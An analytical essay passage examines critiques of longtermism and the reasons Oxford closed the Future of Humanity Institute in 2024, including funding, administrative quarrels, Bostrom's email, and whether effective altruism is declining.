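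Longtermists can reply that a calculation of benefits does not settle what anyone may do. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2021 working paper that became a chapter of the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill apply their argument about what people ought to do only to choices where no serious moral constraint is at stake, such as where to give money. Bostrom likewise offered avoiding existential disaster as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims. But he has been willing to consider extreme measures, suggesting in a 2019 paper that preventing catastrophe might require highly invasive global surveillance.

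This reply refutes the claim that longtermism simply entails mass murder. But many philosophers who accept a rule against killing the innocent think it can be broken when enough lives depend on breaking it, and 10^38 expected lives would exceed a threshold chosen with cities or countries in mind. To rule out mass murder, a longtermist has to make the rule absolute or stop giving full weight to tiny probabilities.

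The second option also has problems, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Suppose someone has a guaranteed benefit and repeatedly exchanges it for a slightly less likely but far larger one. Each exchange looks sensible, but the person ends up with only a tiny chance of a colossal benefit. Anyone who rejects this result must either turn down an exchange at some step, giving up an enormous gain to avoid a very slight extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements has to add up to an improvement.

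A different objection is that the calculation treats escaping one danger as escaping them all. David Thorstad, a philosopher critical of longtermism, develops this point in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024). If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century, with ten billion people living in each, surviving this century would secure only about 100 billion lives on average. Reducing this century's risk by 10^-20 would then be worth a billionth of a life. Longtermists usually answer that the danger is unusually high now and will fall sharply if humanity gets through it. Much therefore depends on this very uncertain forecast.

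In practice, longtermists rarely need such small numbers. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, and that even 1% would deserve serious attention. At those odds, ordinary prudence is reason enough to act. No one could know that a massacre would lower the risk by 10^-20, and the war and distrust that followed might raise it by far more, so a careful longtermist would reject the massacre. Torres worries that careless longtermists could use the theory to excuse one.

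### Crary's objection

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary shares Torres's alarm but rejects the calculation at an earlier step, denying that it makes sense to ask in the abstract whether creating more happy people is a moral gain. She thinks longtermists inherit from effective altruism the mistake of measuring well-being from a detached standpoint. People who look only at totals of well-being, she argues, cannot properly see injustices such as racism, which have a history and depend on particular social arrangements. For this reason she also rejects the philosopher Peter Singer's proposal to drop the emphasis on extinction and return to helping people who are suffering now.

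Crary's main example is climate change. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive 15 degrees of warming, and Ord has written that 13 degrees would be an unprecedented calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Crary finds it outrageous to rank the problem by whether anyone would survive, when warming is already killing and displacing people and the harm falls mostly on racialised and Indigenous groups.

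Crary also cites Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, in which he argued that saving lives in rich countries was substantially more important for humanity's future than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note denying that their lives are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary replies that he has not disavowed the reasoning. This example is more damaging to longtermism than the massacre line, because it concerns a choice that charities face every day.

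Crary's case has the advantage of not depending on Bostrom's character or the history of eugenics. But she goes too far in claiming that the detached method prevents its users from recognising injustice. Singer and the philosopher Jeff Sebo have argued that effective altruists can evaluate social movements and use the qualitative methods of sociology and political theory. Governments also have to compare benefits to different people at different times, especially on climate change, where much of the harm will fall on people not yet born.

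### Money from Musk and Open Philanthropy

Elon Musk's name often came up in coverage of the institute. Menhard introduces FHI as an organisation that had received funding from him, and Ough notes that a Guardian headline about the closure described Bostrom as "Elon Musk-backed". Readers could easily assume that Musk had been the main donor, or that he had bought some influence over the research.

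Musk's contribution was £1m in 2015, made through the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with existential risk to which he had given $10m. The heading of FHI's announcement described the money as funding for research at both Oxford and Cambridge, so Oxford's share may have been smaller. Ough describes the £1m as Musk's only donation to FHI. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave FHI £13.3m.

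The order of events also counts against the idea that Musk set FHI's agenda. The institute had already turned to AI, and Musk praised *Superintelligence* before he became a donor. His gift was the first major funding for technical work on AI safety, so it probably helped the institute do more of what it was already doing. Musk called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy" only in August 2022, when he recommended MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The remark is good evidence that longtermist ideas appealed to a very powerful man, but it doesn't show what his donation bought seven years earlier.

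Ough's history contains a clear case of a funder influencing FHI's choice of topics. In the early days the reinsurance company MS Amlin paid part of the institute's costs, and in return FHI had to do research related to insurance. Later donors attached fewer obligations. Open Philanthropy, the institute's biggest donor, had far more potential influence than Musk, but Ough describes it intervening only once, when FHI asked it to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to grant the institute more autonomy. According to staff, the university did not take this well.

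Donors can also shape a field without giving instructions, which is the more serious form of the charge. Crary argues that longtermism attracts rich backers because it leaves the sources of their wealth unexamined and lets them think of themselves as saviours. Their foundations can then decide which problems receive attention, with little public control. FHI partly fits this pattern, since philanthropists who admired its work on catastrophic risks paid for its expansion. If they had preferred other subjects, a different group of researchers might have grown instead, even though everyone at FHI wrote what they believed. To show that money changed the institute's conclusions, critics would need evidence such as grant conditions, or projects that staff abandoned because no donor would fund them.

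## Does the closure show that the ideology is in decline?

Torres read the closure as a setback for a noxious ideology. This reading combines the claim that Bostrom's 1996 email was the last straw for the Faculty of Philosophy with the claim that the end of FHI is part of a wider decline of effective altruism and longtermism. Neither claim depends on the other. Oxford could have closed a troublesome institute while the institute's ideas were spreading, or closed it over the email without weakening anyone else who shared Bostrom's views.

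### The email as the last straw

The email cannot have started FHI's troubles, because the freeze on hiring and fundraising began in late 2020, more than two years before Bostrom published the email and at least a year before Torres found it. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said they had been consulted before the scandal for a review of FHI's place in Oxford. They wrote that the institute's relationship with the faculty and the university was "already highly dysfunctional" by then.

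The early freeze does not, however, refute the claim that the email was the last straw, since that claim allows for earlier problems. The freeze explains why FHI was weak by 2023, but not why the faculty decided that year to let the remaining contracts lapse. That decision came within a few months of the university's verdict on Bostrom, roughly when one would expect it if the email had been the deciding factor.

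Bostrom says Oxford told him that it was not closing his institute over the affair in which it had just cleared him. This is the main evidence against that explanation, but both sides had an interest in the denial. Bostrom's interest is obvious, and Oxford could hardly have given him the affair as its reason after clearing him. Oxford has published no detailed reasons for the closure, so its failure to contradict Bostrom is only weak evidence for his account.

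A better reason for doubt is that the faculty did not need a last straw to close FHI. Sandberg explains that FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. Under a hiring freeze, an institute staffed this way shrinks until nobody is left. Bostrom told Ough (2025), whose book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* contains the chapter on FHI, that he had expected the faculty to "let us bleed out". On that account, the final decision only made FHI close sooner.

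Bostrom's email may well have hastened the closure. In January 2023 the university publicly condemned the views he had expressed. Ough was told that when FHI's staff asked the university what would happen to them, it would discuss the matter only with Bostrom, whom it had suspended. Jonas Sandbrink, the last full-time researcher in the biosecurity group, resigned over Bostrom's conduct. FHI also needed another part of Oxford to take it in, and the commenter who had been consulted for the review could not imagine that the affair had helped it win allies. Staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the proposed move to the Faculty of Physics, but the physicists would have had their own reason to hesitate once the email was public.

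### The quarrel with the faculty

The rival explanation for the closure is that FHI and its hosts had fallen out over how to run a research institute. According to Ough's history, they disagreed about hiring, paperwork and what counts as good research.

Hiring was the most concrete problem. Bostrom described a faculty used to replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another after 40 years, whereas he wanted to recruit quickly and follow whatever topic looked important. Sandberg said it was nearly impossible to make a senior appointment in any discipline other than philosophy. Yet the institute was growing fast. It launched a governance programme in 2017 and a two-year scheme for young researchers in 2018, and at its peak it had about 40 staff. Open Philanthropy's £13.3m grant was the largest donation in the faculty's history, but FHI never spent a large part of it, because the faculty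 had too few administrators to process new hires and then stopped hiring altogether.

That unspent money fits the reason Oxford reportedly gave Bostrom for the closure, that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. It also rules out a loss of donor confidence as the cause.

The paperwork wore down both sides. FHI's administrators invented a unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI, had an offer of philanthropic money to extend it to the whole world before the second wave. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

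The faculty had grievances too, most of them small. FHI staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. Ough heard that they once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the monthly bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI for four years from 2011 and later ran a similar centre at Cambridge, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the man monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted, sometimes by following a procedure it had been ignoring. He doubted that this would still have worked in the later years, and he thought Oxford had behaved very badly at points.

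Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar complaint from inside the institute in his resignation letter of August 2021. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and prioritized his own research over relations with the university. The letter cannot have caused the freeze, which came earlier, but it reached the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

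People also disagreed about the worth of the research. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said the philosophers valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers had a low opinion of the institute. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that a good part of its work was of low quality. She also thought that Bostrom's stubbornness, useful in a philosopher, had made him miss the signs of trouble as a director.

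Participants in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a LessWrong thread, offered two explanations that centred on FHI's growth. One passage, apparently Sandberg's, compares Oxford to a coral reef with nooks where fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that outgrew its hole. Another participant had heard that the trouble came largely from hiring many junior people for the governance and young researchers' programmes, which the university disliked. This was gossip, and someone else in the thread objected that it told only a small part of the story, but it fits the dates.

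Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who worked at FHI. It is most persuasive where people who admired the institute blame it. Sandberg, for instance, conceded "serious missteps" in communicating with the rest of the university and thought FHI had partly failed to reorganise itself as it grew. Together with the chronology and the unspent grant, the testimony makes the quarrel by far the best-supported explanation of the freeze and a sufficient explanation of the closure.

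Dislike of the ideas could still have played a part. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university had "a weird beef" with the movement. But nobody with knowledge of the faculty's decisions has said that eugenics was a factor. Four months after closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, which promised big-picture thinking about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that the university meant it as a replacement, with new staff and more respect for classical philosophy. If he is right, Oxford wanted to continue work on the subject without the institute.

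### Bankman-Fried and OpenAI

The claim about a wider decline does not depend on whether the email mattered. Torres's evidence for it includes the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried and the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Bankman-Fried was supposed to pay for a great expansion of longtermist work. Ough writes that in the summer of 2022, every other person in the building FHI shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his philanthropy. Toby Ord was apparently one of the few to show reluctance. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed that November, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024, less than three weeks before FHI closed.

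The movement lost a fortune it had been counting on and much of its reputation. FHI's link was looser, and Cherwell traced it through William MacAskill, a friend of Bankman-Fried who was close to the institute. By then FHI could not freely hire or raise funds, so the loss of a prospective donor cannot explain much of its decline.

The struggle at OpenAI was over control of the company. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, its chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Almost all the staff threatened to quit, and within five days Altman was back and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board.

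Many people took the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 as a defeat for effective altruism. The board's stated complaint was about honesty, so the episode may reveal less about longtermism than it seemed to at the time. But it did show that directors sympathetic to these ideas could formally control a leading AI company and still be unable to use that control against the wishes of its staff and investors. That is stronger evidence of weakness than anything in FHI's history.

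### What has shrunk and what has not

University institutes, the movement and its money, and the ideas' influence on people who build or govern AI don't necessarily rise and fall together. Torres's claim of decline is strongest for the institutes.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded at Oxford in 2018 to study how to do the most good, closed at the end of July 2025. When FHI closed, GPI had been the obvious counterexample to the claim that the ideology was in decline. It worked on many of the same questions and had managed to coexist with the same faculty. Ough thought it less "zany" than FHI and easier for other academics to recognise as scholarship. Three days after FHI's closure, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2024) named GPI among the places where FHI's ideas could go on developing.

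The Global Priorities Institute gives no reason for its closure on its farewell page, so the closure cannot be attributed to either Oxford's bureaucracy or a rejection of longtermism. Still, in fifteen months the university lost its two main centres of longtermist philosophy. It also lost a place where people argued against that philosophy. The Global Priorities Institute's list of staff publications includes David Thorstad's papers on the mathematics of existential risk, which undercut some of the grandest longtermist claims.

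Many of the researchers carried on elsewhere. Haggstrom's list also included the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Mimir Center in Stockholm, which Sandberg joined. By 2025, Ord, MacAskill and others were at Forethought, a nonprofit based in Oxford with no tie to the university. FHI's governance programme had already left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Bostrom's website later listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. The researchers lost some academic prestige, but the moves also freed them from referees and appointment panels, which ought to worry critics who think longtermists have too much influence and too little scrutiny.

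The state of the movement is harder to judge. According to *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, a critical essay by a sympathiser, the Centre for Effective Altruism reported growth in 2026 at every stage of involvement that it measures, and suggested that talk of the movement's "death" was largely over. These figures come from an organisation whose job is to produce growth. The essayist still thinks that effective altruism is dying, but says that the worry is not mainly about membership or engagement figures. Both could be right, since a movement can recruit well while its thinking stagnates.

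Another insider, the blogger strangecosmos, describes GiveWell in *The sad decline of effective altruism* as perhaps the last organisation in the movement that has not declined. GiveWell evaluates charities working on global poverty. One of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, left it, turned to AGI and now works on safety at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. On this account, effective altruism has declined partly because its people moved from poverty to AI, as longtermists wanted. This decline is therefore a success for the part of the movement that Torres most objects to.

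Open Philanthropy, the main funder, still operates, now under the name Coefficient Giving. Its chief of staff, Max Daniel, was in the first cohort of FHI's scheme for young researchers and later helped to run the scheme. His career shows that FHI's alumni still have a place at the funder, but not how much of its money goes to longtermist causes or whether that share is rising.

FHI's ideas have spread furthest through its people. Ough counts dozens of former FHI staff at the leading AI companies, in think tanks and in government agencies. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who both spent time at the institute, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Every major language model now depends on it. By the time Ough wrote his article in 2024, Leike had left his post as head of alignment at OpenAI to join Anthropic.

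A job at an AI company is weak evidence of what a person believes, and even weaker evidence of what the company does. Leike and Christiano's method spread because it made models more useful, and a firm can adopt it without caring about the far future. The evidence on governments is also dated. Sandberg lists appearances before the British parliament, secondments to government and a quotation from Ord's book in Boris Johnson's 2021 speech to the United Nations. This evidence shows that officials listened before the closure, but not that they still do.

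A more recent essay by an opponent, Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), which first appeared in Compact, describes effective altruism as an ideology that "holds sway over many Silicon Valley elites". It adds that many adherents gave up the name after the scandals. An opponent has some reason to exaggerate the ideology's reach, but if people keep the beliefs and drop the label, the number of self-declared effective altruists will fall even if the ideology has not declined.

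### Accelerationists in the same bundle

The TESCREAL acronym creates a further difficulty for Torres's reading. If the bundle includes both accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, and the people who fear it, then Altman's return to OpenAI only moved power from one part of the bundle to another. Altman also knew FHI's ideas, and before OpenAI existed he had called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Ough raises the possibility that executives like him would have been less aware of the power of AGI if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

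Torres can consistently say that effective altruism has had a terrible few years while the TESCREAL bundle as a whole has remained influential, because effective altruism is only one part of the bundle. In November 2023, Torres wrote that effective altruism, not the whole bundle, had fallen from its heights. Torres could likewise treat the closure of FHI as a defeat for longtermism alone.

But if the cautious wing loses and the reckless one wins, someone who fears the whole bundle has little to celebrate. Brennan's doubt about whether the label is informative matters here, because it covers both the people who tried to remove Altman and many of those who cheered his return. The label therefore cannot explain why one side won, and almost any result in a fight over AI leaves some "TESCREALists" in charge. To claim that the ideology is in decline, Torres has to specify which part of it is declining.

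Neither Torres nor Gebru is known to have said in 2025 or 2026 whether the bundle as a whole is gaining or losing power. The closest is an undated podcast interview with Torres, Population Balance's *Highway to Hell*, which presents transhumanism, longtermism and effective altruism as the ideas behind tech billionaires' hopes of building a godlike AI, becoming immortal and colonising space. It uses Bankman-Fried as an example of the harm that effective altruism does. The interview portrays a dangerous ideology held by very rich people, which fits poorly with the idea that the ideology is in decline.

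Gebru told the Truthdig audience that her main interest was eugenics in the AGI movement. From that standpoint, the closure of a philosophy institute in Oxford is a side issue. The ideology would suffer a defeat if companies stopped trying to build AGI, but they have tried harder since April 2024.
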